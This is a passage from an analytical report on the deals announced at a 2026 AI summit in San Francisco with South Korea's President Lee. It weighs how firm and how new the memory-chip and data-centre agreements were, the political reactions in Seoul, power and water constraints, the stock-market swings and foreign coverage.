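| Samsung and Broadcom | About $200 billion, to 2030 | Memorandum |
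| Naver and Nvidia | $1 billion | Planned investment, with conditions |
| Naver and Brookfield | Up to $9 billion | Non-binding term sheet |
| Hyundai with Nvidia and Waymo | None | Joint plans |
| Samsung SDS and Anthropic | None | Partnership agreement |

In their joint announcement, Nvidia (2026) and SK gave no price or volume for the memory. They also did not say how the $500 billion would be divided among equipment, construction and chips, as Converge Digest pointed out in *SK Group and NVIDIA Outline $500B-Plus AI Initiative*. Shilov (2026) likewise wrote in *Nvidia and SK Group enter $500 billion AI partnership* that the deal involved a lot of money but came with little to no detail.

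The Broadcom figure is equally imprecise. *Samsung, SK Group seal $950bn deals as Korea hosts AI powers* (Gulf Times, 2026), a Reuters story, values Samsung's memorandum with Broadcom at "up to" $200 billion, but *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (박, 2026) values it at "more than" $200 billion. A contract would have settled whether $200 billion was a maximum or a minimum. *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력* (조, 2026) reports that the two companies had begun talks on contracts of this size, which is probably the most accurate description.

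Korean stock-exchange rules support this reading. A listed company must report any single supply contract worth at least 5% of its annual revenue, or 2.5% for very large companies. Samsung did so in July 2025 for a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, at first without naming the customer. A firm Broadcom order would have been 12 times as large as the Tesla contract and well above the threshold, but Samsung announced a memorandum instead.

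Kim's phrase "advance contracts" was therefore premature for the two largest deals. The best evidence of firm orders at the summit came from Amodei, who said Anthropic had signed supply deals with Samsung and SK hynix. He gave no details, and it is unclear whether those deals are included in the $950 billion.

### How much was new?

Kim Yong-beom told foreign reporters on 23 July that long-term contracts already under discussion would be announced all at once (이, 2026, *김용범 “삼성·SK하이닉스, 美 빅테크와 새 메모리 장기 계약 발표할 것*). A political argument soon followed in Seoul over who deserved the credit.

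Several of the projects were public before Lee's trip:

- **October 2025:** Nvidia announced plans to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 processors, including over 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, as 郑 (2026), in *英伟达与韩国SK集团达成5000亿美元合作*, recounted.
- **June 2026:** Nvidia and SK hynix agreed to develop memory together for several years, and SK Telecom planned a gigawatt-scale data centre with Nvidia's technology, according to Nvidia's *Seoul Purpose*. Naver announced the first 55 megawatts of its own project the same month.

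The main additions in July were the dollar figures, the Broadcom memorandum, Anthropic's gigawatt and outside money for Naver. The figures rest partly on customers' forecasts. At the summit, SK chairman Chey talked about Nvidia's projected memory needs over the next five years and said he expected Huang to ask for more the next time they met.

### Data centres, Naver and Hyundai

Kim said Korean and foreign companies would jointly pursue about 5 gigawatts of AI data centres with roughly 2 million processors. The projects he named total 5 gigawatts if AWS and Naver each account for one, in addition to Nvidia's two and Anthropic's one. But Anthropic intends to join data centre projects that SK Telecom already has under way, so its gigawatt could overlap with Nvidia's two.

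Up to 4 of the 5 gigawatts belong to SK, so Kim was mostly naming partners and customers for data centres already in the June investment plan. That is useful progress, because a data centre needs customers to recover the cost of building it. But adding the 5 gigawatts to the June plan would count most of them twice.

Naver's project has the clearest terms, which are more modest than Kim described. He spoke of $10 billion for a gigawatt-scale "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a large AI data centre. Nvidia (2026), Naver and the investment firm Brookfield announced that the planned money would help expand Naver's Sejong site from 55 to 200 megawatts by 2028. In its summit log, Nvidia puts that at about 100,000 processors.

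At $10 billion for 200 megawatts, a gigawatt would cost about $50 billion, close to SK's $46 billion. Naver would need about $40 billion more to reach its goal of a gigawatt.

Even the $10 billion is not certain. Nvidia will invest its $1 billion only if Naver secures at least $9 billion of committed financing from elsewhere, and Brookfield's offer of up to $9 billion is not binding. If Brookfield withdrew, Naver would have to replace that money or risk losing Nvidia's too. Nvidia has a commercial reason to invest, because Naver will spend much of the money on Nvidia's processors.

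Hyundai and Nvidia plan a standard "robot reference platform" that universities and start-ups can use to develop and test robots. Hyundai also announced an "autonomous vehicle foundry" with Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The name suggests that Hyundai would build vehicles for other companies' driving systems, much as a chip foundry makes chips that other companies design. These projects matter more to Lee's second pledge, on using AI quickly, than to his promise about supply.

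Anthropic and Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, also agreed to sell Anthropic's Claude models to Korean businesses and train engineers to install and run them, according to *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms* (Nam, 2026).

### The pension fund's memorandums

On 25 July the National Pension Service, which invests South Koreans' public pension savings, signed memorandums with six Silicon Valley venture capital firms. The firms included Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Sequoia Capital, Nguyen reported. The parties discussed investing more in Korean start-ups and in companies around the world.

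These memorandums are not part of the $950 billion, and the government announced no amount for them. The pension fund could put savings into the American firms' funds, and those firms could invest in Korean start-ups. Only the investment in start-ups would bring foreign capital into South Korea. The pension fund also has to earn good returns for future pensioners, so it can't choose investments just because they help the government's AI plans.

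### What had happened by December 2026

Memory sales progressed the most. On 29 July, days after the summit, SK hynix said it had finished negotiating long-term supply agreements with more than ten customers (조, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여곳과 메모리 장기계약…예치금 등 재무적 장치 포함"*). By 28 October it had signed 14.

The agreements usually last five years and cover more than half of SK hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권, 2026) reported that prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer, and that customers pay deposits to back their purchase plans. These terms are much firmer than a letter of intent, although the price ranges and deposit amounts are secret.

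SK hynix also said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that this includes orders still under negotiation, so the claim is partly a forecast. Customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply.

Samsung had signed agreements with 10 large customers by 29 October and was negotiating with 10 more. It had sold all the HBM it expects to make in 2027. It aims to commit 60–70% of its 2030 capacity to long-term agreements (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*). Samsung did not say whether Broadcom was one of the 10.

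Neither company gave a dollar total, but the $750 billion can be checked against SK hynix's revenue. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of 104.6 trillion won. At the October exchange rate, that is about $79 billion, or $315 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level and long-term agreements covered half of it for five years, the agreements would be worth about $790 billion.

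The $750 billion figure is realistic at late-2026 prices, but those prices are extraordinarily high, and SK hynix was keeping 80% of its revenue as operating profit. If prices halved, the same chips would bring in $375 billion. The agreed price ranges should limit such a fall, but by how much depends on the minimum prices, which are secret.

Some customers are also now asking for shorter stacks of HBM, with 8 layers of memory instead of 12, so that a limited supply can equip more processors. SK hynix expects this to have little effect on its business, partly because each layer in the next generation will hold more, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

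The data centres will take longer. SK Telecom's first site with Nvidia is due to open in 2027, but it is likely to be a small part of the 2 gigawatts, because large-scale construction may not start until 2028.

### Do the deals support the first pledge?

The long-term agreements are good evidence that buyers do not expect to replace Korean memory soon. Companies rarely commit for five years and pay deposits if they think another supplier will be available next year. However, the shortage weakens this evidence, since buyers will sign with anyone who has chips. Anthropic, for example, named Micron as well as Samsung and SK hynix as partners in May.

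The agreements also help Lee keep his promise to prevent future shortages, because a manufacturer with guaranteed customers can build with less fear of a slump. Hsiao (2026) suggests in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* that memory's usual boom-and-bust cycle is giving way, at least for now. But SK hynix can still slow down, because it will put up the shells of its new plants early, then open clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. If demand weakens, South Korea could have large, half-empty buildings and still be short of memory in the next boom.

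The data centre deals help Lee's plan for an AI hub but make South Korea more dependent on Nvidia, which will give SK Telecom priority access to its newest systems.

None of the deals does much to help Lee fulfil his boldest promise, to keep supplying the world "under any circumstances". Long-term agreements commit customers to buying chips, but they cannot protect a factory from a blockade or a power failure. Supply contracts also commonly excuse a manufacturer that cannot deliver because of war or disaster, so the buyers might not be entitled to compensation in the kind of crisis Lee had in mind.

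## How did South Korean politicians and newspapers respond?

The opposition People Power Party accused Lee of stating the obvious and taking credit for the companies' work, while Lee's Democratic Party called the visit a diplomatic success. The opposition was mostly right about the memory deals, which the companies would almost certainly have made without Lee. The government has a better claim to credit for the data centres, which need power lines and permits. In editorials, Financial News and The Korea Times welcomed the summit but called for faster work on electricity and water.

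### Charges and replies

Jang Dong-hyuk, leader of the People Power Party, responded on Facebook on 25 July, within hours of the speech. He asked why Lee had travelled all the way to San Francisco to say something obvious, and why he had gone to the United States at all when he couldn't handle tariff talks. The news site Pressian quoted the post at length and added that Jang's own ten-day trip to the United States before the June local elections had been controversial.

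Jang also wrote that the stock exchange's "sidecar", a five-minute halt to computer-driven trading after a sharp move in share futures, had gone off on ten trading days in a row. He said small investors were losing their money while Lee travelled at leisure. The speech cannot have caused those halts, because Lee gave it after the ten days, on a Saturday, Korean time. Sharp rises also trigger the sidecar, so ten days of halts show a turbulent market but not necessarily a falling one.

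On 27 July, Jeong Jeom-sik, the party's floor leader, accused the government of "putting its spoon" on the companies' table, a Korean expression for joining a meal that others have prepared. He said Lee had twisted companies' arms and then stolen their achievements. Jeong asked whether Lee had needed to take busy chairmen to San Francisco for a beer party when he could have made the announcement in Seoul. Pressian reported that he called the event another image-making show.

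Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's acting leader, told a party meeting the same day that the visit was a "shining achievement" of practical diplomacy. He said it had put Korean companies at the centre of the AI supply chain and turned Lee's vision into concrete investment and cooperation. He also praised the "family" toast at dinner as a sign that the world's leading companies wanted to work with South Korea. Calling the investment and cooperation concrete was premature, since most of the agreements were still memorandums or letters of intent.

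Ha Joon-kyung, Lee's senior secretary for economic growth, answered the charge about credit on SBS radio that day. He accepted that private companies were leading the projects but said the projects were far too large for any one company to carry out alone. 전자신문 reported that he compared the government's role to priming a pump, because it had connected the companies and laid the national groundwork.

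The two sides argued about whether the speech contained anything new, whether the government brought about the deals, and whether the trip was worth making.

### Was the speech new?

Most of the speech was not new. Three of the four pledges went back to 2025 in some form, and the June investment plan, AI for All and the Global AI Hub were public before the trip. The main new element was the promise to foreign customers that South Korea would keep them supplied "under any circumstances".

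The complaint that the speech was "obvious" fits it less well than the complaint that it was "old". Hardly anyone disputes that South Korea is strong in memory chips, but Lee's promise of uninterrupted production through any crisis is open to serious doubt. Jang would have had a stronger argument if he had called that promise unrealistic.

Members of his party had also criticized the June plan as a state-controlled allocation of strategic industries for political reasons, according to Slow News' *A 475.5 Trillion Won Mega Project Emerges*, an English digest of the Korean press. The amount in the title is a tenth of the plan's actual size.

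### Did the government bring about the deals?

The evidence suggests that the companies, rather than Lee's trip, started the talks on memory chips. SK hynix finished negotiating its first long-term agreements within five days of the speech, which is too soon for the talks to have begun with the trip. Lee's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had also said before the summit that the deals were under discussion. NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* mentions that Huang had visited South Korea the month before.

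SK also didn't need Lee to find it customers. Its chairman, Chey Tae-won, expected AI demand for memory to grow by 60% to 100% in 2027 and spoke of "enormous lobbying and pressure" from buyers.

Ha's argument about size is therefore weak for memory supply contracts, since even a large one needs only a seller and a buyer. The government probably influenced when and where the companies announced their plans, and perhaps persuaded them to present them as one package.

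His argument is much stronger for data centres and new factories. SK Telecom can buy processors, but it can't approve its own site or build the national grid. Under the June plan, the state may pay up to the full cost of underground power lines, water recycling and renewable energy facilities. Amodei asked Lee directly for help with data centre approvals.

Other guests also cared about the government's role, according to Financial News's report of Kim's briefing. Kim said Altman referred to the government's three "megaprojects" (chips, data centres and physical AI) by name, and Tan asked Lee to give Samsung and SK hynix plenty of support, for the sake of AI worldwide as well as South Korea. Kim had an interest in telling these stories, but they are plausible because both men's companies need more Korean memory. They are better evidence that the June plan matters to customers than that the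 trip produced contracts.

Ha Jung-woo, the former presidential AI adviser who now helps run the National AI Strategy Committee, described a similar division of work in September. He said that only the United States and China could leave AI competition to private companies. In other countries, he said, the government should provide laws, institutions and money, while companies do the research and carry out the projects. 안 (2026) reports in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요* that he also wanted an AI industry that could eventually run without state support. This division of work supports the government's claim to have helped, but leaves most of the credit for any particular deal with the company that made it.

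Jeong's two accusations, that Lee coerced companies and that he claimed their achievements as his own, can both be true if they apply to different decisions. The government may have pressed Samsung and SK to build in the southwest, where neither had planned a memory plant before, but it had much less influence over whether Nvidia bought memory from them.

### Who claimed the credit?

Lee was more careful about credit than his supporters. In the speech, he said the companies behind the new investment initiative had "forged" it "over time", and he thanked their leaders. When he presented the June plan, he had bowed deeply to the chairmen of Samsung and SK and thanked them on behalf of the people. It is hard to accuse Lee of stealing credit here, though Jeong could fairly call this a show.

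Han gave much more of the credit to diplomacy, and so did some news desks. The headline of 최 and 성 (2026), *韓, 글로벌 빅테크와 9500억弗 ‘AI 협력’... 李대통령 방미 ‘AI 세일즈’ 결실*, calls the $950 billion the fruit of Lee's "AI sales". The headline of 박 (2026), *이재명 방미 ‘AI 빅딜’, 1375조 반도체 동맹 뜬다*, announces a "big deal" and a chip alliance. Kim, whom 박 quotes, was more cautious, saying that Samsung and Broadcom had signed a memorandum and that SK would "proceed with" cooperation on supply. Readers who saw only the headlines could easily have thought that Lee had secured $950 billion of orders.

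### Was the trip worth making?

Lee could have given the same speech in Seoul, as Jeong said. Huang's June visit shows that at least one of the American executives was willing to travel there. But getting all four to Seoul on the same day would probably have been harder, and Lee also used his San Francisco stop to meet venture capital firms.

Opening one large data centre a month sooner could have saved enough to cover the cost of the trip many times over, though officials could have sped up a permit without leaving Seoul. At SK's prices, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $46 billion. If a finished site stood idle for a month while it waited for a permit or a power line, the interest would come to about $190 million at 5% a year. Kim, however, promised only "early" results from the megaprojects.

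Jang's criticism on tariffs concerns Lee's priorities. The executives Lee met do not set tariffs, but they have influence in Washington and good grounds to oppose the threatened tariff on memory chips, so he had a reason to court them. But he could answer Jang's criticism only by securing a better tariff agreement.

### What the editorial writers wanted

The editorial in the business daily Financial News, *U.S. AI Summit Showcases South Korea’s Semiconductor Standing* (2026), called the summit a success and more than a diplomatic event. The newspaper was impressed that Altman and Amodei, who lead rival companies and disagree about safety, had shared a stage. It called the declaration a beginning and asked the government for power, water and careful trade diplomacy between the United States and China. It also wanted South Korea to take a leading part in setting international rules on AI safety,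 though Lee had made no specific proposal on the subject.

The English-language Korea Times was also favourable. Its editorial *Korea's ambitious AI vision* (2026) called the two days in San Francisco unprecedented and credited the government with firm political will. It also reported calls for specific figures in the memorandums and warned about competition, noting that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had raised money in a stock-market listing the day before. Using a comparison from Chey, it added that American pressure might hold back South Korean chipmakers, as it had held back Japan's in the 1980s.

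The Korea Times editorial also draws on a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which urges South Korea to become an "ecosystem power", a country whose companies control the standards, interfaces and platforms that others have to use. This definition is a useful test of Lee's word "irreplaceable", because Nvidia needs SK hynix's memory but decides how fast that memory has to run, and so sets the terms on which SK hynix competes.

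The Korea Times also asked for researchers in advanced technology to be exempt from the 52-hour limit on the working week. South Korea's two main union federations opposed such an exemption when parliament debated it in 2025, arguing that long hours harm workers' health. Longer hours might speed up the design of new chips but would do little to ease the current shortage, because manufacturers don't have enough factory space.

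Lee did not mention factory workers in the speech. On 24 July, Pressian had published an article with a headline about chemicals that still kill workers in the chip industry. A promise of uninterrupted production needs to include workers' safety, both for their own sake and because an accident can stop a plant.

### The southwest, power and water

South Korea's conservative and progressive newspapers had already argued in late June over the investment plan behind the speech's first pledge. The "multi-hub production network" in the speech includes four memory plants that Samsung and SK plan to build in Honam, the country's southwest. Honam is the Democratic Party's traditional stronghold, so the party's opponents immediately saw the choice of site as political.

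The digest in Slow News covers both sides:

- **Chosun Ilbo**, a conservative paper, called the water and electricity plans unrealistic in an editorial. Its writers said that Honam met only 20% of its own water needs and that the government had not decided who would pay for storing electricity.
- **JoongAng Ilbo**, also conservative, wanted the government to dispel the suspicion that it had forced the companies' choice of site for the sake of regional balance.
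- **The Hankyoreh**, a progressive paper, saw no basis for claiming that Honam was an especially poor place for industry.

Politicians from the south-east objected too. Lee Cheol-woo, governor of North Gyeongsang province, predicted that more than 470 chip companies in his area would move to Honam. His figure seems much too high, because suppliers can sell to a new plant without closing their old ones. Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party lawmaker, expected land speculation and called on officials and Democratic Party lawmakers to disclose what they owned in Honam. Such disclosure is a sensible precaution for any project that makes farmland valuable.

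There is a good economic case for spreading the chip boom beyond the Seoul region. In the first quarter of 2026, that region's economy was 5.2% larger than a year earlier, while Honam's had not grown. But a plant that lacks power or water can be a bad investment even if it helps a poor region.

The new plants would need 6.3 gigawatts of electricity. The southwest has about 8 gigawatts of renewable capacity, more than any other region, but solar panels in South Korea average only about 15% of their maximum output. If most of that capacity is solar, it supplies about 1.2 gigawatts on average, a fifth of what the plants need, and existing customers already use it. Park Joo-heon, a professor at Dongduk Women's University, criticised the government for relying on batteries and other storage without estimating how much storage it would need or what that would cost.

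The dispute about water is more evenly balanced. The government plans for 650,000 tonnes a day, while JoongAng Ilbo put the need at 800,000. The state water company can add 400,000 to 500,000 tonnes by itself, enough for half to three-quarters of the need, depending on the estimates. The Hankyoreh pointed out that users take only about 40% of the water they are entitled to from the region's two main rivers. Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, said several sources together could supply over a million tonnes.

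Lee Joong-yeol, who directs a water welfare research institute, replied that spare capacity is useless if a drought empties the dams. The objection is serious, because Gwangju came close to rationing water in early 2023. The government's figures may hold in a normal year, but President Lee promised production through any crisis, so he needs a plan for drought.

### Lee's approval ratings

Slow News quoted an unnamed Democratic Party lawmaker who described the mood in mid-August, saying that Lee's approval ratings were falling and that the party increasingly feared this could destabilise the government. If the lawmaker was right, the speech did not give Lee a lasting rise in popularity. The remark is weak evidence of how far support had fallen, because it included no figures and followed a hard-fought contest for the party leadership.

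It also does not show that the San Francisco speech hurt him, because other issues could have affected more voters directly than a speech to executives. In the same week as the speech, the Democratic Party adopted a plan to end prosecutors' power to conduct supplementary investigations. Conservative editorial writers were still attacking the resulting bill in early August, according to Slow News. The government was also considering higher property taxes, and the stock market was turbulent.

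A small change in the polls could be sampling error. South Korean pollsters usually question about 1,000 people, so each result has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 4.4 points. Even a larger change after 24 July would be weak evidence of the speech's effect unless the pollster had also asked people why they changed their minds.

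## How did technology companies, investors and foreign observers respond?

The American executives praised South Korea more strongly than their commitments justified, and most of them needed Korean memory chips. Share prices in Seoul rose about 1% on the first trading day after the speech and fell almost 11% on the next, mostly for reasons unrelated to the events in San Francisco. Foreign newspapers paid more attention to the $950 billion of company deals than to the declaration.

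### What the executives said

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of a "golden age for Korea" in his private meeting with Lee and again on stage that day, according to Nvidia's log of the summit. He also said that Nvidia could not have built its AI supercomputers if Koreans had not invented high-bandwidth memory. That is mostly fair, since SK hynix made the first such chips in 2013, though it developed them with AMD, Nvidia's rival.

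Sam Altman of OpenAI said "this incredible AI revolution" would not have happened without Korea. Herald Business reported that he added that anyone who wanted to imagine what AI would do elsewhere should look at South Korea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the country contributed at every level, from semiconductors to talent. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, speaking by video, promised several more years of investment in Korean AI infrastructure.

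Hock Tan of Broadcom offered to take an active part in developing a Korean frontier model, a subject Lee had left out of the speech. Unlike Altman and Amodei, Tan has no models that would compete with a Korean one, and a Korean developer looking for an alternative to Nvidia could buy Broadcom's custom chips.

| Executive | What the company wants from South Korea | What it committed to around the summit |
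|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nvidia | Memory; buyers for its processors | A conditional $1 billion investment in Naver; several years of funding for a laboratory at KAIST |
| Altman, OpenAI | Memory; paying users | Nothing in the main agreements |
| Amodei, Anthropic | Memory; data centres; business customers | Supply deals with undisclosed terms; a data centre memorandum |
| Tan, Broadcom | Memory; customers for custom chips | A memorandum with Samsung |
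| Nadella, Microsoft | Server memory; cloud customers | Further investment, with no amount given; a plan to buy memory from SK hynix |

Altman praised South Korea in the broadest terms, but OpenAI was not a party to any of the main agreements. Some Korean executives made plans sound firmer than they were. Naver's founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke of $10 billion coming into his company, although Nvidia's share was conditional and the rest came from a non-binding offer. Herald Business quotes him naming Broadcom as the second investor, but it was the investment firm Brookfield.

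The praise is still weak evidence that the executives meant what they said. A buyer who publicly admits he can't do without his suppliers weakens his position in price talks, and the heads of Samsung and SK were sitting beside Huang and Altman. But the shortage was probably so obvious that the buyers had little left to hide, and they may also have hoped that goodwill would get them chips sooner.

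### How much memory do the customers want?

SK chairman Chey Tae-won gave the most detailed account of demand. AsiaOne reported that Tan had told him Broadcom would probably need more memory than was available, and that Anthropic regularly checked on future supplies. OpenAI had urged SK to sell it chips directly.

AI developers usually get HBM inside processors that they buy or rent. If OpenAI wants to buy memory itself, it may be planning for processors of its own design. Chey said Anthropic was making its own "computing power", possibly a reference to a Reuters report that the company was considering designing chips. Anthropic said it had nothing new to announce. Such chips would reduce the developers' dependence on Nvidia but not on South Korea, because they would still need HBM.

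Chey's account may overstate demand, since two companies can ask SK for memory to meet the same need. If OpenAI wants 100 processors, it might ask for memory for 100 of its own, while Nvidia asks for memory for the 100 it hopes to sell to OpenAI. SK then receives requests for enough memory for 200 processors. Buyers also tend to ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of it. The deposits in SK hynix's later supply agreements should discourage this by making exaggerated requests expensive.

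Chey's company sells memory, so he also gains when customers expect a shortage. At the summit, he acknowledged that some people thought the companies' investment figures were exaggerated, and said the sums might be unfamiliar but were not empty.

Three months later, Huang was still optimistic about demand but more open to new suppliers. In Berlin on 22 October, he dismissed fears of a memory glut in 2029. When asked whether Nvidia might use chips from the Chinese maker CXMT, he said Nvidia had an "open mind", as 권 (2026) reported in *젠슨 황 "2029년 메모리 공급과잉 없다"*. He also said that Nvidia would keep buying large amounts of LPDDR, a low-power memory first used in phones. CXMT could more plausibly compete in LPDDR than in HBM. Huang did not commit to buying from CXMT, but the possibility alone helps Nvidia bargain with Samsung and SK hynix.

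### What happened to share prices?

Investors in Seoul could first react to the speech on Monday 27 July. The KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, had fallen almost 6% the previous Friday, hours before the speech.

| Trading day | KOSPI at close | Change | Samsung and SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 24 July, before the speech | 6,691 | −5.7% | Down over 8% and over 7% in the morning |
| Monday 27 July | 6,756 | +1.0% | Up 1.8% and 3.4% |
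| Tuesday 28 July | 6,024 | −10.8% | Down 13.4% and 14.7% |
| Wednesday 29 July | 5,663 | −6.0% | Down 5.2% and 9.6% |
| Thursday 30 July | 5,594 | −1.2% | Chip shares lost their early gains |
| Friday 31 July | 6,595 | +17.9% | Up about 25% and 28% in the morning |

The index fell by 16% and then recovered, ending the week 1.4% below its level before the speech. The morning figures for the two Fridays come from 每日经济新闻's *韩国KOSPI指数跌幅扩大至6%，SK海力士跌超7%* (2026) and Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks stage dramatic rebound, trigger buy-side sidecars* (2026).

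Any market effect would be easiest to see in Monday's trading. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, said the partnership with American companies had supported investors' mood while CXMT's stock-market debut in Shanghai made chip shares more volatile. Lee Hyo-jin (2026) quotes him in *KOSPI ends slightly higher after intraday swings* and reports that foreign investors sold a net 2.89 trillion won of shares that day.

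The clearest effect was on Naver, whose shares rose 8.4% after Nvidia announced a plan to buy 4.5% of the company for $1 billion. That price values Naver at about $22 billion, so the rise added roughly $1.8 billion to its market value.

SK hynix's shares reacted much less relative to the size of its announcement. Monday's 3.4% gain added a little under $30 billion to the company's value, based on roughly 700 million shares. News of $750 billion in unexpected sales should have raised the shares far more, so investors probably expected most of those sales already or doubted that the letters of intent would become contracts. But the shares were so volatile that month that the rise could also have been chance.

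### Why did shares crash on Tuesday?

News organisations gave different explanations for Tuesday's crash:

- **Chinese competition.** CXMT's shares had risen more than fivefold on their first day. ABC News' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026), an AP story, reports analysts' view that Chinese chipmakers and AI start-ups might cut into the profits of companies whose shares had soared.
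- **American chip shares.** Nvidia had fallen 5% overnight and Micron 2.7%, according to 성 (2026), in *코스피, 미·중 악재로 폭락⋯장중 6천피 붕괴*.
- **The Middle East.** Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) blamed rising tension there, surging oil prices and worries about American interest rates.

The oil explanation fits poorly with the AP's report that oil prices fell that day and that the United States and Iran had held back from attacks for three days. Competition from CXMT is more plausible, but investors had known for weeks that the company would list its shares. Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, also thought little money would move to CXMT, because foreigners could not yet trade its shares freely.

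Analysts said on Wednesday that worries about AI demand and events abroad were not enough to explain the size of the fall in share prices (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*). They also blamed funds that use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily gains and losses of a single share, such as Samsung or SK hynix.

Suppose investors put 100 won into a fund that promises twice the daily return on SK hynix shares. The fund needs 200 won of exposure to the shares. If they fall 10%, the exposure drops to 180 won and the investors' money to 80 won. The fund now needs only 160 won of exposure, so it sells 20 won's worth, which pushes the price down further. After a 10% rise, it buys 20 won's worth. Funds like this amplify crashes and rebounds regardless of the cause, so the size of a move is a poor measure of how important that day's news was.

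The selling continued despite good company news. SK hynix shares fell 9.6% after the company reported record quarterly earnings on Wednesday and said it had finished negotiating its first long-term agreements. This was firmer news than anything it had announced in San Francisco.

The swings had also started well before the summit. The KOSPI fell 7.9% on 2 July, 9% on 13 July and 6.4% on 16 July. By 29 July it was almost 40% below its 19 June peak. Lee Yeon-woo (2026) reported in *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* that Friday's record rise came during a rally in technology shares, and that foreign investors bought 7.22 trillion won more than they sold. The index fell 4.6% on 6 August, according to *KOSPI tumbles 4.6% as chip stocks falter* (Jun, 2026). It would be a mistake to blame President Lee's speech for the crash or to credit the deals with the recovery.

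### Foreign coverage

The Reuters report gives a good idea of the balance in foreign coverage. In AsiaOne's version, three of the 23 paragraphs describe Lee's message, while 12 concern chip supplies, data centres and the customers' plans. The report doesn't mention AI for All, the Global AI Hub or the AI Universal Basic Society. The Jakarta Post ran the same story, and the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarised it, so there was less independent reporting than the number of foreign articles suggests.

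Taiwanese publications also focused on business. Newtalk's headline mentioned the chip shortage and the $950 billion. Chen (2026) wrote in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai join Jensen Huang and Korea's President Lee*, an article for the trade publication DIGITIMES, that the meetings presented South Korea as a cornerstone of global AI infrastructure.

The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta gave the speech more space. In *Упор на ИИ*, Oleg Kiryanov (2026) called the declaration the visit's central political document and described Lee's pledges on supply and fast use of AI. But he too left out the promises to poorer countries and ordinary citizens, and his headline was about the $950 billion.

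In South Korea, Newsis reported intense foreign interest in the summit, under a headline that also began with the deals. This emphasis is understandable, since a $500 billion partnership is newsworthy to investors everywhere and most of Lee's pledges were not new, but it means many foreign readers learned at most about half of his message.

### What did foreign analysts make of it?

Kiryanov also cited specialists who found the sums impressive but warned against too much enthusiasm, because many of the arrangements would take years and some were only memorandums or general plans. He didn't name the specialists and was writing in a state newspaper, so this is not a strong source, but the companies' own announcements support the warning.

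Chanlett-Avery and Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute were more favourable. They took the $950 billion largely at face value and were more interested in diplomacy. In their view, South Korea can link major powers with middle powers, and rich countries with poor ones, because it has advanced technology, relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its own experience of escaping poverty. They saw President Lee's travels as a way to reduce dependence on an unpredictable Trump administration while keeping the US alliance.

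South Korea's experience and aid plans make it a credible partner for poorer countries, but it will find it harder to take a middle position between the United States and China. The San Francisco deals tie its data centres more closely to Nvidia and Anthropic, and SK hynix needs American permission to bring advanced equipment into its plant in Wuxi, China. Washington can therefore limit South Korea's cooperation with China, even in Korean-owned factories.

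Chanlett-Avery and Lee also asked whether flourishing commercial ties in AI could strengthen cooperation between the two allied governments. They worried that President Trump's transactional approach might reduce cooperation on sensitive military technology.

Commercial ties are more likely to help South Korea with tariffs than with security restrictions. American buyers of Korean memory would share the cost of chip tariffs, so they have reason to oppose them. Joint projects also give officials practical problems to solve together. But the US government is willing to make American companies lose business over security restrictions, and South Korea's role as a supplier did not exempt it in June, when Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

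### Other governments and later references

Lee asked for nothing specific from any foreign government in the declaration, so Washington, Beijing, Tokyo and Taipei had little to accept or reject. Their decisions on tariffs, export controls and support for their own chipmakers will affect his pledges far more than a diplomatic statement would. China's support for its memory industry, for example, directly affects how long South Korea stays hard to replace as a memory supplier.

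Later references to the declaration are also a poor measure of its influence. Haggard's article on free AI for Koreans connects that programme with the San Francisco pledges, but AI for All and the Global AI Hub have their own names and budgets, so officials can carry them out without mentioning the speech. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a foreign company cited Lee's offer of a test bed as its reason for trying out robots in a Korean factory.
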